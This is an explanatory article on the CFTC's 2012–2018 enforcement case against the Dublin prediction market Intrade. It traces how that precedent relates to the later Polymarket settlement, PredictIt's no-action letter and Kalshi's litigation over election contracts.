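# The Intrade case as a precedent in the US disputes over Polymarket and Kalshi

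## What the Intrade case decided

Intrade was an online prediction market based in Dublin. It listed event contracts, which pay according to whether a stated event happens, and Americans knew it mainly for its odds on presidential elections. On 26 November 2012 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US federal agency that regulates futures, options on commodities and swaps, sued Intrade and its owner, Trade Exchange Network, in a case that lasted until 2018. Lawyers and commentators have returned to the case in the disputes over two later prediction markets, Polymarket and Kalshi.

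Every Intrade contract was what traders call a binary option, which pays a fixed sum, in this case $10, if a condition is met and nothing otherwise. The CFTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2012) includes an example from Intrade's website in which a customer buys shares at $6.00 and sells them the next day at $7.50, for a profit of $1.50 a share. A customer who held on would gain $4.00 a share if the event happened and lose $6.00 if it did not. Before fees, that bet breaks even on average when the event has a 60 percent chance, so people read a $6.00 price as a 60 percent forecast. Intrade told its customers that it only matched buyers with sellers and did not bet against them.

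### The ban on off-exchange options

Intrade came under the CFTC's authority because its contracts counted as options. The Commodity Exchange Act, the federal law that the CFTC enforces, prohibits offering commodity options in violation of the agency's rules. One of those rules, Regulation 32.11, banned soliciting or accepting orders for such options unless they were traded on an approved exchange or exempt. To sell them to the American public, a business had to use a registered exchange (legally, a "designated contract market"), which is a trading venue that the CFTC has approved for general use. Neither Intrade nor Trade Exchange Network had ever been a registered exchange.

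Intrade claimed an exemption in September 2005, when its owner notified the CFTC that Intrade would operate as an "exempt board of trade", a lightly supervised market open only to wealthy participants. An individual needed more than $10 million in assets, or more than $5 million if the trade managed a risk to something the person owned or owed. The CFTC alleged that Intrade never asked its American customers about their assets.

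When the CFTC (2012) announced the suit, its director of enforcement, David Meister, said the rule was needed because trading on a registered exchange lets the agency police the market and protect its integrity. The rule governs where a contract trades and who may buy it, so a gold contract that was lawful on a registered exchange was unlawful on Intrade. But the agency had registered only one such prediction market in its history, HedgeStreet, as the lawyer Zwirb pointed out in *CFTC Charges "Prediction Market" with Violating the CFTC’s Off-Exchange Options Trading Ban*.

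### From the 2005 settlement to the 2012 complaint

The CFTC had already charged Trade Exchange Network in 2005 with selling off-exchange options to Americans between January 2003 and May 2005. The company settled the same day. The order named six contracts as examples, including contracts on crude oil, gold, the euro, the yen and the US central bank's interest-rate announcements. Trade Exchange Network agreed to stop offering prohibited options to Americans, pay the CFTC a civil penalty of $150,000, and show a pop-up notice when an American tried to order a contract closed to US customers.

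That promise to attach a notice to particular contracts makes sense only if both sides understood that Americans could go on trading others. Much of Intrade's business was at stake, since the 2005 order put US customers at up to 40 percent of the total, according to CBS News' *Feds charge Intrade with allowing illegal bets*. The same report describes a 2009 email in which, according to a customer, Intrade told him that crude oil and gold were unavailable to Americans because of a request from the CFTC. So the company seems to have blocked at least some contracts for at least some of the time.

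The CFTC's staff began checking compliance in December 2011. In March 2012 the agency gave Trade Exchange Network about two weeks to cure its violations, and in November it sued over the period from September 2007 to 25 June 2012. The complaint had three counts:

- Intrade and Trade Exchange Network had both sold options to Americans off-exchange.
- Trade Exchange Network had broken the 2005 order by offering prohibited contracts again, omitting the pop-up notices and failing to name a new US contact for the agency after its lawyer withdrew.
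- Both companies had knowingly filed false annual certificates, for 2008 and 2009, stating that only eligible wealthy participants traded on Intrade.

Later arguments about election betting often turn on which contracts the CFTC was complaining about. The CFTC gave these kinds and examples:

- gold, such as whether a gold futures contract would close at or above 1,000 on 30 December 2011, and crude oil
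- currencies, such as whether the euro would close at or above 1.0000 US dollars on the same date
- the US economy, including the unemployment rate, gross domestic product and whether a recession would occur in 2011
- banking, such as whether 75 or more US banks would fail during 2011
- war, such as whether the United States would take overt military action against North Korea before the end of 2011

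The complaint names no election or sports contracts, although Intrade was famous for its election odds and the country had voted three weeks earlier. The CFTC therefore did not sue Intrade for running election markets. But it never conceded that election contracts were lawful, and it introduced its lists of contracts with phrases such as "among others", which left it room to argue that further contracts were unlawful. CBS News reported at the time that it was unclear whether the regulators thought every trade by an American on Intrade was illegal, and the agency declined to elaborate.

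Since 2010, a separate provision of the Act, the special rule, has let the CFTC bar event contracts on war and certain other subjects from registered exchanges if they are against the public interest. The CFTC did not invoke this rule against Intrade, which had offered contracts on war. It objected to the North Korea contract for the same reason it objected to the gold contract, which was that Intrade had sold an option to the American public off-exchange.

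### Why Intrade shut out Americans, and why it closed

Within hours of the suit, Intrade announced that US residents could no longer use its real-money markets and must begin closing their accounts. In a notice reproduced by GBH, Intrade blamed "legal and regulatory pressures". No judge had issued a ruling that day. The CFTC had asked for an injunction against taking American orders in violation of the Act, which was narrower than Intrade's decision to bar US residents from all its real-money markets, including those on the Academy Awards.

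Still, Intrade made the decision under legal pressure. The complaint sought up to $140,000 for each recent violation or triple the companies' gains, whichever was higher, and a company accused of failing to separate permitted contracts from prohibited ones had an obvious reason to stop trying. The Regulatory Review's *Crackdown Forces Intrade to Drop Americans* is nonetheless accurate in saying that Intrade "decided" to ban US customers from all its real-money markets. The company soon added that it would announce a new kind of exchange open to Americans.

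People tend to conflate the exclusion of Americans from Intrade in November 2012 with the halt in all trading on 10 March 2013. In its closure notice, quoted in WAMC's *Add its own demise to Intrade's list of blown calls* (2013), Intrade said it had discovered circumstances that might include "financial irregularities", and that Irish law therefore required its directors to stop trading, settle all open positions and freeze payments. A month before the halt, its auditors had raised concerns about payments to the accounts of its late founder, John Delaney, according to Newsday's *Free-range bettor site Intrade closes*. By April the company was short of $700,000 and close to insolvency, CNNMoney's *Intrade faces liquidation* (2013) reported, and it asked customers with more than $1,000 in their accounts for "forbearance", in effect a loan from their balances. *Updates from Intrade* (Blackman,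 2013) reproduces a November 2013 press release in which the company promised to restore that money in full.

No court ordered Intrade to close, and the evidence does not show that it would have survived without the CFTC's lawsuit. The directors said they stopped because of the company's finances, and the auditors' concerns support them. Beard (2013), in *At Intrade, all bets are off due to financial probe*, called the lawsuit a "potentially fatal blow", and the loss of so many customers must have hurt a company with a shortfall in its accounts. The case may also have kept Intrade from reopening. In November 2014 a notice on its website said the company was working hard to resolve the case so that it could resume business.

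### The rulings of 2015 and 2018

By the time the court ruled, Intrade had not traded for more than two years. On 31 July 2015, Judge Royce Lamberth of the federal district court in Washington gave the CFTC summary judgment on two of its three counts in *Commodity Futures Trading Com'n v. Trade Exchange*. Summary judgment is a ruling without a trial, made when the material facts are not in real dispute.

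Lamberth rejected the companies' narrow definition of "option". Powell (2015) explains in *Event Prediction Contracts Were ‘Commodity Options’ Within CFTC Jurisdiction* that Lamberth acknowledged there was little case law, but found that the contracts had the features of what the trade calls binary options, which the CFTC had regulated before. Lamberth also deferred to the agency's reading of the statute under the *Chevron* doctrine, which then required courts to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law.

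Lamberth then held that commodities were not limited to the physical goods listed in the Act, and that Intrade's contracts on climate and weather and on US economic numbers were also commodity options. A narrower reading would have covered a contract on gold or crude oil but not one on the unemployment rate. This holding is the most far-reaching part of the ruling. Someone could use it to argue that election contracts are commodity options too, but that would extend the ruling to a subject the CFTC had not included in its complaint.

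Lamberth found that Trade Exchange Network had offered Americans contracts identical to ones the 2005 order prohibited and had not told them which contracts they could not trade. The two companies kept separate bank accounts and tax returns, but they shared directors and offices and mixed their funds, so he treated them as a single enterprise. In a separate opinion, he held both in contempt for disobeying an order to hand over documents and produce their chief executive, Ronald Bernstein, for questioning. They had resisted that order by citing Irish data protection law.

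According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in District of Columbia Orders “Prediction Market” Companies to Pay* (2018), the court found that the companies illegally let Americans trade 5,503 different off-exchange binary option contracts on commodities under the agency's authority. Two other figures concern blocking under the 2005 order. Intrade did not block US customers from trading 2,027 prohibited contracts, though Powell adds that it did block 443. All three figures count contracts rather than trades or customers. The companies also lifted some blocks, which may explain part of the gap between 2,027 and 5,503, but the CFTC's announcement does not reconcile the numbers. It also doesn't divide the 5,503 contracts by subject, so the total is not evidence that any of them concerned elections or sports.

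Lamberth did not grant summary judgment on the charge of false certificates, and the CFTC later dropped it voluntarily, so no court found that Intrade had lied to the agency. The CFTC never charged the companies with defrauding anyone, although Finance Magnates' *Remember Intrade?* reported the eventual penalty as one for "defrauding" customers.

The 2015 ruling permanently barred both companies from violating the Act again but left the amounts they owed to be decided later. The companies then agreed to give up almost $250,000, which went back to US customers. The CFTC also wanted a $3 million penalty. Intrade objected that this was out of proportion to the offence, and the CFTC was already disputing that argument in December 2015, according to Law360's *U.S. Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Trade Exchange Network Limited et al* (2012). The judgment in the U.S. District Court for the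 District of Columbia's *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Trade Exchange Network Limited* (2018), signed on 5 July 2018, awarded the CFTC the full $3 million. Lamberth cited the seriousness of the violations and the companies' "brazen defiance" of the 2005 order. Because the penalty reflects a repeat offence, a first-time offender could reasonably argue that it should pay less.

### How far the case binds anyone else

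Lamberth's court is a trial court, so his opinion binds only the parties to the case. Other judges may follow it if they find the reasoning convincing, but even judges in the same courthouse may disagree. By contrast, Supreme Court decisions bind every lower federal court, and a court of appeals' decisions bind the trial courts in its circuit.

The requirement that an operator have a registered exchange or an exemption before it sells commodity options to the American public follows fairly directly from the text of the regulation. The broad reading of "option" and "commodity" is more open to challenge, because Lamberth relied partly on deference to the CFTC, and the Supreme Court abolished *Chevron* deference in 2024. A judge who faced the same question now would have to determine the best reading of the statute independently. The regulations have also changed. In a February 2026 brief, reproduced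 in *2026 Membership Book FINAL* (2026), the CFTC still describes an event contract as a binary option, but explains that commodity options must now comply with its rules for swaps, a class of derivative that includes some contracts on events with economic consequences.

A settlement carries even less legal weight, because no judge has heard an opponent contest the agency's theory. The 2005 order bound Trade Exchange Network, which had consented to it. When the CFTC later sued over breaches of that order, it brought that count against Trade Exchange Network alone, even though it alleged that the two companies operated as one business. The CFTC's 2022 order against Polymarket was also a settlement. Such orders can still change how other companies behave. Soon after the suit, The Regulatory Review predicted that other prediction markets might shut out Americans altogether, rather than just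 close their commodity contracts to them, to avoid ending up in Intrade's position.

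## The view that a platform must register or keep Americans out

Polymarket, a prediction market that had opened in New York about a year and a half earlier, settled charges with the CFTC in January 2022. It then blocked its American users, much as Intrade had done nine years before. In both cases the CFTC held that anyone who sells event contracts to the American public needs a registered exchange, wherever the business is based and whatever technology it uses. A platform that cannot or will not register can operate safely only by keeping Americans out.

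### What registration is for

The best argument for the rule is that registration imposes duties on an exchange. The CFTC described them in *In the Matter of Blockratize, Inc. d/b/a Polymarket.com*, its order against Polymarket's parent company. A registered exchange may list only contracts that are hard to manipulate. It must act against market distortion, limit the size of traders' positions, control its own conflicts of interest, protect its finances and computer systems, and keep records that it gives to the agency. Prediction markets arguably need such rules more than a wheat market does, because a single person can sometimes decide how an event turns out or learn the result early.

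Customers can't check any of this for themselves. In announcing the order, CFTC (2022) urged people to check a company's registration before sending it money and to be wary of unregistered companies. Intrade's customers, for example, learned of the company's shortfall only in 2013, after the CFTC had sued. A registered exchange must open its books to the CFTC, so the agency would have had a better chance of finding the shortfall in time if Intrade had registered.

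Vincent McGonagle, then the CFTC's acting director of enforcement, said that derivatives markets must obey the law "regardless of the technology used". He was referring to "decentralized finance", meaning financial services that run as software on a blockchain, a ledger shared among many computers.

### The order of 3 January 2022

The CFTC pointed to evidence that Polymarket was running an exchange, even though its contracts were programs on a blockchain and its customers paid in a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar. Polymarket wrote the questions, and a committee of its staff settled disputes about the answers. Nearly all the trading came through its website. Even an expert who traded directly on the blockchain needed the site to find out which event a contract referred to. To open an account, a customer supplied only an email address and a username.

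From June 2020 Polymarket had offered more than 900 markets, with over $130 million in trading volume. The markets covered the price of Bitcoin, inflation, Covid-19 case counts, whether the Tokyo Olympics would take place and whether Donald Trump would win the 2020 election. Most consisted of a "yes" contract and a "no" contract whose prices added up to $1, so if "yes" cost 75 cents, "no" cost 25.

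The CFTC found that each Polymarket market was a pair of binary options and that these were swaps. The Commodity Exchange Act's definition of a swap includes commodity options and contracts whose payment depends on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". A platform on which many people trade swaps with one another must register as an exchange or as a swap execution facility, a type of venue closed to ordinary retail customers, and Polymarket had not registered as either.

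The agency did not explain what economic consequence the event in each market had, though one is easy to identify for the Olympics or a presidential election. Polymarket waived a hearing and judicial review, and neither admitted nor denied the findings, so no judge considered whether the definition covers every market on the site.

Polymarket agreed to pay $1.4 million, roughly 1 percent of its trading volume. The CFTC said it had reduced the penalty because the company volunteered documents and explained its technology to the agency's staff. Polymarket had until 14 January 2022 to stop offering trading that broke the Act, wind down those markets and make customers' money available. It had until 24 January to certify that it had done so.

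Although the two cases are similar, the CFTC did not rely on the Intrade case in its order against Polymarket, which cites no earlier cases and does not mention Intrade or Trade Exchange Network. The CFTC may not have needed to, because Polymarket was not contesting the charges and the swap definition already addresses contracts on events. In the Intrade case, the CFTC had to persuade Judge Lamberth that the contracts counted as commodity options.

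The order also does not require Polymarket to block Americans. It forbids only trading that breaks the Act, although The Block's *Bipartisan senators call for CFTC investigation into Polymarket after fake bets report* says the company agreed to block them. Blocking was Polymarket's way of complying. Moving the company abroad would probably not have been enough alone, since the CFTC described the markets as operated from the United States "and/or" accessible to people there.

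### Intrade and Polymarket compared

| | Intrade | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| Legal ground | Ban on off-exchange options | Ban on off-exchange options, and failure to register a venue for swaps |
| Place of business | Dublin | New York |
| Earlier CFTC order | Yes, against its owner in 2005 | None mentioned |
| How the case ended | Court judgment after more than five years | Settlement on the day the CFTC filed charges |
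| Penalty | $3 million, plus almost $250,000 returned to customers | $1.4 million, reduced for cooperation |
| Election contracts among the CFTC's examples | No | Yes |
| US customers | Intrade barred them on the day of the suit | Polymarket blocked them after the order |

The CFTC invoked the options ban in both cases. It could also bring a swap charge against Polymarket because Congress had created the registration requirement in 2010, and that charge made its task easier. The cases also support the claim that location is no defence, since the agency pursued both a company in Dublin and a company in New York for selling to Americans.

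The difference in penalties mostly reflects conduct, since Polymarket, unlike Intrade's owner, had no record of violations and settled. A platform contacted by the CFTC can conclude that it helps to cooperate, but the two penalties give little indication of how much an unregistered market would owe if it contested a first offence and lost.

Polymarket's election market is the detail most relevant to later disputes. The CFTC had named no election contract in its complaint against Intrade, but it named one in the Polymarket case. Still, it objected to the lack of registration, and that objection applied equally to the Bitcoin markets. The agency mentioned the special rule on gaming, war and similar subjects in a footnote but did not use it.

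### The argument that exclusion sends Americans offshore

Opponents of exclusion argue that people who want to bet on an election will still want to after a platform excludes them. Some will disguise their location, and others will use a site that doesn't check it. They will then have less protection than on a lawful American market, and the rest of the public will lose a forecast. John Aristotle Phillips, who founded the American prediction market PredictIt, makes the point about forecasts when he says that such markets beat the polls and help people understand the future. Polymarket now presents itself to Americans in similar terms, according to the Associated Press' *Polymarket is in a high-stakes race to win back trust* (2026).

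Intrade's history supports the claim about forecasts better than the claim about going offshore. Its American customers were already trading offshore, in Dublin, and the CFTC's complaint was that they could. The public did lose a well-known set of odds within four months of the exclusion. But the company's missing money had a lot to do with that, and a regulator could fairly cite the missing money as the reason for keeping Americans away.

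The CFTC responds to the wider argument by saying that a lawful route exists. Its 2022 announcement noted that the United States had registered exchanges for binary options, and McGonagle told companies to approach the agency first. This answer was weak in 2012, when the CFTC had registered only one prediction market in its history. It was stronger by 2022, because Kalshi, a New York company founded to trade event contracts, had obtained registration in 2020. But registration did not guarantee that an exchange could list the contracts customers most wanted, and Kalshi soon sued the agency over election contracts.

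Polymarket's next four years offer a better test than Intrade because the company survived. It told Steves, in *CFTC fines Polygon-powered binary options platform Polymarket $1.4 million*, that it was not shutting down, and it continued as an international platform. The Associated Press reported that Americans "regularly found ways around the prohibition" but did not estimate how many. The critics were therefore right that a block does not keep everyone out. Still, more Americans would very likely have lost money on an open Polymarket than on the blocked one, since having to evade a block puts off casual customers.

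Americans could still see Polymarket's prices while they were barred from trading there, and by election day in 2024 traders had wagered more than $3.3 billion on the site on that year's presidential race. If anything, the episode gave the CFTC's side a talking point about market surveillance, because the only body checking the market was the company that ran it. In October 2024 Trump's odds on Polymarket rose well above those on rival sites, and four accounts turned out to hold about $30 million in bets on him. Polymarket, which did not cap individual positions, investigated and found that all four belonged to one French trader. It saw no evidence of manipulation. The trader, who may simply have been right, made about $85 million when Trump won.

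The forecasting argument also applies to less of the business than it used to. Politics made up about 69 percent of Polymarket's trading volume in October 2024, the month before a presidential election, but less than 6 percent in July 2026, when sports made up about 82 percent. Politics will always have a larger share in an election season, but Americans now mostly gain access to sports betting, where forecasts have little value to the public.

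### How Polymarket came back

On 13 November 2024, eight days after the election, FBI agents searched the home of Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, and took his phone. The Justice Department was reportedly investigating whether the company had let Americans trade. That investigation and a parallel one by the CFTC ended in July 2025 without new charges. News of their end came from Polymarket's side, and the Justice Department declined to comment to Front Office Sports. By then the Trump administration, which was friendlier to prediction markets, had taken office. Without charges or a published explanation, other platforms cannot learn from the outcome how effective a block on Americans has to be.

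The same month, Polymarket announced that it was buying QCEX for $112 million, eighty times the 2022 penalty. QCEX owned a clearinghouse and a small registered exchange called QCX. The CFTC amended the exchange's registration in November 2025, and Polymarket reopened to Americans on 2 December.

Americans did not get the old site back. Polymarket US takes dollars and offers far fewer contracts than the international platform, which runs on cryptocurrency and remains officially closed to Americans. The company's executives told the Associated Press that they keep the two platforms separate. Bloomberg Government's *Polymarket Seeks CFTC Blessing to Bring Main Exchange Back to US* (April 2026) reported that Polymarket had discussed lifting the ban on the international platform with CFTC officials, but the two were still separate in July.

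This seems to be a success for the enforcement view. The CFTC insisted on registration, and Polymarket, which had operated without it, eventually paid a great deal to get it. A less flattering reading, which also seems true, is that Polymarket built a global business while unregistered, then used the proceeds and its investors' money to buy a licence that a smaller company could not have afforded.

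Polymarket's return to the US has also tested how much registration protects customers. Tupikova (2026), in *WSJ*, describes a Wall Street Journal investigation which found that a payment processor was rejecting more than 80 percent of Polymarket's US deposits as fraudulent in February 2026. The company's compliance chief wrote up the problem and then resigned. A registered exchange can evidently have serious control failures, but the CFTC has the authority to inspect this one and order changes, which it never had over Intrade.

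The Journal found that Polymarket had paid young creators to film themselves winning fake trades. The Defiant puts the campaign at more than 1,100 videos between December 2025 and mid-May 2026. Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff alleged in *Letter to Chairman Selig CFTC* (Office of Senator Curtis, 2026) that Polymarket was using such marketing to steer Americans to the offshore platform despite the 2022 order. A proposed class action described in Law360's *Polymarket Accused Of Using Fake Wins To Woo US Users* also alleges that the settlement barred the company from advertising to Americans. The order has no separate advertising ban, but it requires any "offering, solicitation or trading" to comply with the Act, and inviting Americans onto an unregistered platform would be hard to reconcile with that requirement.

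News outlets reported in June 2026 that the CFTC had opened a new investigation of Polymarket. The agency told The Block that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. PYMNTS's *CFTC Investigation of Polymarket Broadens Compliance Questions for Prediction Markets* (2026) notes that the reported inquiry concerns marketing and consumer protection, whereas the 2022 case concerned registration.

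The CFTC now objects to registered exchanges keeping Americans out. In November 2026 it told them to stop blocking users by state or explain themselves within 30 days, according to *CFTC Tells Prediction Exchanges to End State Geofencing* (Tupikova, 2026). The order is relevant to a separate dispute with the states, several of which treat Polymarket's contracts as unlicensed gambling.

### PredictIt and the option of asking permission

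PredictIt offered Americans real-money contracts on elections for years without registering with the CFTC. In October 2014, with the Intrade case still in court, CFTC staff gave Victoria University of Wellington in New Zealand a "no-action letter", a statement that they would not recommend enforcement if the university ran a small non-profit market for research. Under the letter, PredictIt could admit up to 5,000 traders per question, each with at most $850 at stake. In August 2022 the staff withdrew the letter, saying that the university had broken its terms, and told PredictIt to close its markets by 15 February 2023. PredictIt and its supporters sued. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit let the site stay open in January 2023 and ruled that July that the agency had probably acted arbitrarily, because it had not properly explained the withdrawal. The two sides settled in July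 2025 on terms that raised the cap on each trader's stake to $3,500 and removed the limit on the number of traders. That September the CFTC also approved a registered exchange and clearinghouse for PredictIt.

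## The view that a registered exchange may list election contracts

Kalshi had been a registered exchange since 2020, which is what the CFTC wanted of Intrade and Polymarket. When it tried to list contracts on control of Congress in 2023, no one could accuse it of selling them off-exchange. The dispute was over which subjects a registered exchange may list contracts on, a question the Intrade case did not address.

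### The special rule and the Nadex order

From 1974 to 2000, an exchange had to satisfy the CFTC that each new contract served an economic purpose and was not contrary to the public interest. Congress then replaced that requirement with self-certification, under which an exchange files its own statement that a contract is lawful and can open trading one business day later.

The special rule of 2010 restored a limited veto to the CFTC, which can block a contract that involves certain subjects if it also finds the contract contrary to the public interest. The subjects are activity that is unlawful under federal or state law, terrorism, assassination, war, gaming, and any similar activity that the CFTC identifies by regulation. Elections are not among these subjects. The rule applies only to contracts listed by registered exchanges and swap execution facilities, so the CFTC could not have used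 it against Intrade, which was neither.

The CFTC implemented the special rule in 2011 with Regulation 40.11, which was stricter than the statute. The regulation prohibited exchanges from listing any contract that "involves, relates to, or references" one of the five named subjects, and it did not mention a public-interest finding. The agency left "gaming" undefined, though it agreed that a definition would help and said it might write one later.

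The CFTC first barred contracts under the special rule on 2 April 2012, when it barred all fourteen election contracts that Nadex, the registered exchange formerly called HedgeStreet, had self-certified. Four were on which party would hold a majority in the House or the Senate, and ten were on individual presidential candidates. The CFTC equated gaming with gambling and treated buying an election contract as a bet on a contest between candidates, according to its 2026 proposal to rewrite Regulation 40.11, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations*. It also found that the economic effects of an election were too unpredictable for the contracts to work as a hedge, that businesses could not use the contracts' prices to set other prices, and that trading might harm the integrity of elections.

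The CFTC sued Intrade less than eight months later. Unregistered markets could not sell options to the American public, but registering would not have let Intrade keep offering election contracts, its best-known product, because registered exchanges could not list them. That left Americans few places to trade on elections besides the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small university project that the CFTC's staff had tolerated since 1992.

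The Nadex order was a much closer precedent for Kalshi than the Intrade case. It concerned a registered exchange, applied the special rule and covered almost the same contracts as Kalshi's, whereas Judge Lamberth had to decide whether Intrade's contracts were commodity options at all. But the order was an agency decision that no court had reviewed.

The judge who decided Kalshi's case did not mention Intrade in her opinion. The CFTC's 2026 proposal discusses the Nadex order at length but leaves Intrade out of its history of the agency's dealings with prediction markets. That history also omits the Polymarket order, probably because it mostly covers what the agency has let markets list rather than whom it has sued.

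### The ban on Kalshi's contracts

Kalshi self-certified its contracts on 12 June 2023. A buyer chose a chamber of Congress and a party, and received $1 if that party controlled the chamber on a set date and nothing otherwise. The party of the Speaker of the House, or of the Senate's president pro tempore, determined which party counted as controlling the chamber. Kalshi barred trading by candidates, campaign and party staff, employees of major polling organisations and their immediate families.

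On 23 June the CFTC opened a 90-day review and asked Kalshi to hold the contracts back. Two of the five commissioners dissented because they did not think the contracts involved any listed subject. On 22 September the agency banned the contracts, with one commissioner dissenting and another abstaining.

The CFTC repeated its gaming argument from the Nadex order and added that the contracts involved unlawful activity, because betting on elections is a crime in many states. Both arguments depended on a broad reading of "involve". The agency looked at the contract "as a whole" and asked, among other things, whether trading it amounted to one of the activities listed in the statute. Kalshi argued that only the event mattered, and that an election is neither a game nor a crime.

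### Judge Cobb's reading of the statute

Kalshi sued in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, which had also decided the Intrade case, and won. Judge Jia Cobb gave her reasons on 12 September 2024 in *KalshiEX LLC v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission*. Unlike Lamberth, she did not have to defer to the CFTC's interpretation, because the Supreme Court had abolished the *Chevron* doctrine that summer.

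Cobb began with "gaming", which dictionaries define as playing games, or playing them for stakes, though she acknowledged that some also equate it with gambling. The CFTC had cited definitions of gambling that covered staking money on any uncertain event, which would make every event contract gaming. She concluded that such a broad definition had to be wrong because Congress had given the agency power over a short list of subjects.

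The CFTC also had a narrower definition of gaming, which was staking money on a "contest of others". It took the phrase from a federal law on internet gambling, which uses it in defining "bet or wager". Cobb pointed out that the Commodity Exchange Act uses neither "bet" nor "wager". The federal law that does refer to gaming covers gambling run by Native American tribes, and it connects the term with categories of games such as bingo. Even in the internet gambling law, "contest" appears next to sporting events and games of chance, so Cobb thought it might cover a pageant but not an election. She added that the CFTC had never reviewed Kalshi's contracts on the Oscars, which she considered a contest.

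The two sides agreed on what "unlawful activity" means but disagreed about what it means for a contract to "involve" it. Cobb tested the CFTC's reading against the other subjects on the list. She reasoned that buying a contract can never amount to war, terrorism or assassination, so for those subjects "involve" must refer to the event the contract is about. She found no principled reason to give the same word a different meaning for gaming and unlawful activity.

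Cobb then considered how far the CFTC's reading would extend. Many states define illegal gambling as staking money on any uncertain event. If the CFTC could review a contract whenever buying it would break some state's law, it could review any event contract, including one on snowfall. That would restore the general review that Congress abolished in 2000. The CFTC replied that this would not happen because federal law would preempt, or displace, the state laws. She could not see why federal law would displace a state's ban on all event contracts but not its ban on election bets.

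The CFTC's hardest question for Kalshi was what "gaming" could refer to if only the underlying event counted. A football match is a game, but it can take place without anyone betting on it. The CFTC cited a 2010 Senate exchange in which a senator said the special rule would prevent contracts on events such as the Super Bowl. Cobb replied that her definition of gaming included playing games, so the rule could cover such contracts. Even if gaming meant only betting on a game, the rule would still cover a contract on the winner of the World Series of Poker. She was also wary of relying on one senator's remarks, and all the senator's examples were sports.

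Her argument from consistency seems hard to answer, because the CFTC needed a meaning of "involve" that worked for only two of the five named subjects. She left unchanged the registration requirement that the CFTC had enforced against Intrade, and restated it when she described the law.

### Hedging and the integrity of elections

Because the contracts fell outside the special rule, Cobb did not consider whether they were against the public interest. Both sides had argued the point at length.

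Kalshi argued, in part, that election contracts let people insure themselves against losses. It gave the example of a beachfront property owner who offsets lost rent by buying a contract that pays if a hurricane reaches the area. A company that expects to lose a tax credit if the Senate changes hands could similarly buy a contract on which party controls Congress.

The CFTC answered that control of a chamber has no "sufficiently direct, predictable, or quantifiable economic consequences". A new majority still has to pass a law, and the president may veto it. The agency also thought that a fixed payment, available only every two years, was poorly suited to hedging. These criticisms are fair, but an imperfect hedge can still be useful. A hurricane contract has the same weakness, since a storm can reach the area and leave a particular house untouched.

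The CFTC had a stronger argument about elections themselves. Someone who has bet on a race has a reason to spread false stories about a candidate, or even to vote for the side they bet on. A candidate's supporters could also buy contracts to push up the price and make the candidate look stronger than the polls suggest. The agency added that it was not equipped to investigate misconduct in elections. Better Markets, a Washington group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, supported the CFTC in court and warned of similar dangers.

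Kalshi's ban on trading by candidates, campaign staff and pollsters deals with some conflicts of interest, but it does little about an outsider with money and a social media account. However, partisans already have strong reasons to mislead voters, and there is little direct evidence on how much a market adds to those reasons.

### The trader who backed Romney on Intrade

The best-documented case comes from Intrade. The economists David Rothschild and Rajiv Sethi obtained the record of trades in its market on the winner of the 2012 presidential election for the last two weeks before the vote. Each account had an anonymous identifier, so they could reconstruct what every trader bought, held, won and lost. In *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure*, they found that a single trader placed about a third of all the money bet on Mitt Romney in that period and lost almost $4 million when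 Barack Obama won.

During those weeks Intrade gave Romney a noticeably better chance than the British betting exchange Betfair did. Traders normally close such a gap by buying where the price is low and selling where it is high, but the Romney trader's steady buying helped to sustain it. Rothschild and Sethi thought it plausible that the trader was trying to influence public perceptions, but trading records cannot establish motive. The trader may have been hedging or simply sure that Romney would win. An American could not easily have gone to Betfair for better odds, because it did not accept US customers.

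The study supports part of the CFTC's argument, because one person apparently helped to hold up a price that journalists treated as a forecast, at a cost that was small next to a presidential campaign's budget. But Rothschild and Sethi studied only trades, so their data cannot show that the price changed anyone's vote. Anyone who compared Intrade's prices with Betfair's could also see that something was odd. The same tactic would probably cost much more in a larger market, where more traders are ready to bet against a price they think is wrong.

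The French trader who bet heavily on Trump through Polymarket was also suspected of manipulation, but he won his bets. A large one-sided position is therefore weak evidence of manipulation. To learn more, an investigator needs the trader's identity and communications, which the CFTC can obtain far more easily from a registered exchange than from a Dublin company like Intrade. To that extent, the Romney case also supports letting registered exchanges list election contracts, if Americans are going to trade them somewhere.

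### The end of the lawsuit

The CFTC appealed and asked the federal appeals court in Washington to suspend Cobb's ruling in the meantime. On 2 October 2024 a panel of three judges refused. They took the danger to elections seriously, but held that the agency had not shown that Kalshi's contracts were likely to cause irreparable harm during the appeal. They did not decide whether Cobb had read the statute correctly, and they left the CFTC free to ask again with better evidence. Kalshi could now offer election contracts, about five weeks before the presidential vote.

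In May 2025, after a change of administration, the CFTC dropped the appeal, so no higher court has ruled on Cobb's interpretation in this case. Her opinion therefore has the same limited authority as Lamberth's in the Intrade case.

### From a proposed ban to the rule of December 2026

While Kalshi's lawsuit was pending, the CFTC tried to settle the question by regulation. In May 2024 it proposed a definition of gaming that would have included elections. It also proposed to treat every contract on a listed subject as contrary to the public interest, with no separate finding for each one. The agency withdrew the proposal in February 2026, under a new chairman, Michael Selig, citing state regulatory action and the litigation over its jurisdiction.

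The proposal of June 2026 went the other way. The CFTC wrote that its reasoning in both the Nadex and Kalshi orders had been incorrect, and adopted a test close to Cobb's. A contract would involve a listed activity only if something that happens in that activity determines how the contract settles. The agency gave several examples:

- A contract on whether Iran starts an armed conflict in the Strait of Hormuz involves war. A contract on how much crude oil passes through the strait does not, even though fighting would affect the answer.
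- A contract on whether someone will commit murder involves unlawful activity. A contract on whether a court convicts the fraudster Bernard Madoff does not, because a conviction is a lawful act.

The CFTC applied the same test to Kalshi's contracts and concluded that, despite state laws against betting on elections, they did not involve unlawful activity because they settle on the outcome of an election. The CFTC also proposed to define gaming as an activity that people typically engage in for recreation or to entertain others, with rules and measurable results that depend on luck, skill or athletic ability. Elections have rules and measurable results, but they would not count as gaming under this definition because they are not held for recreation or entertainment.

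The proposed procedure also favoured exchanges. The CFTC would have to open a review within 10 days of a contract's listing and issue any ban within 90 days of opening it. If it missed that deadline, the contract could stay listed. The CFTC could ask the exchange to suspend trading during the review but could not require it to. A contract listed in September of an election year might therefore pay out before the review ended.

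When the CFTC asked for views in the spring, it received about 3,500 comments, including a letter in which eight senators, among them Jeff Merkley, called for a complete ban on election contracts.

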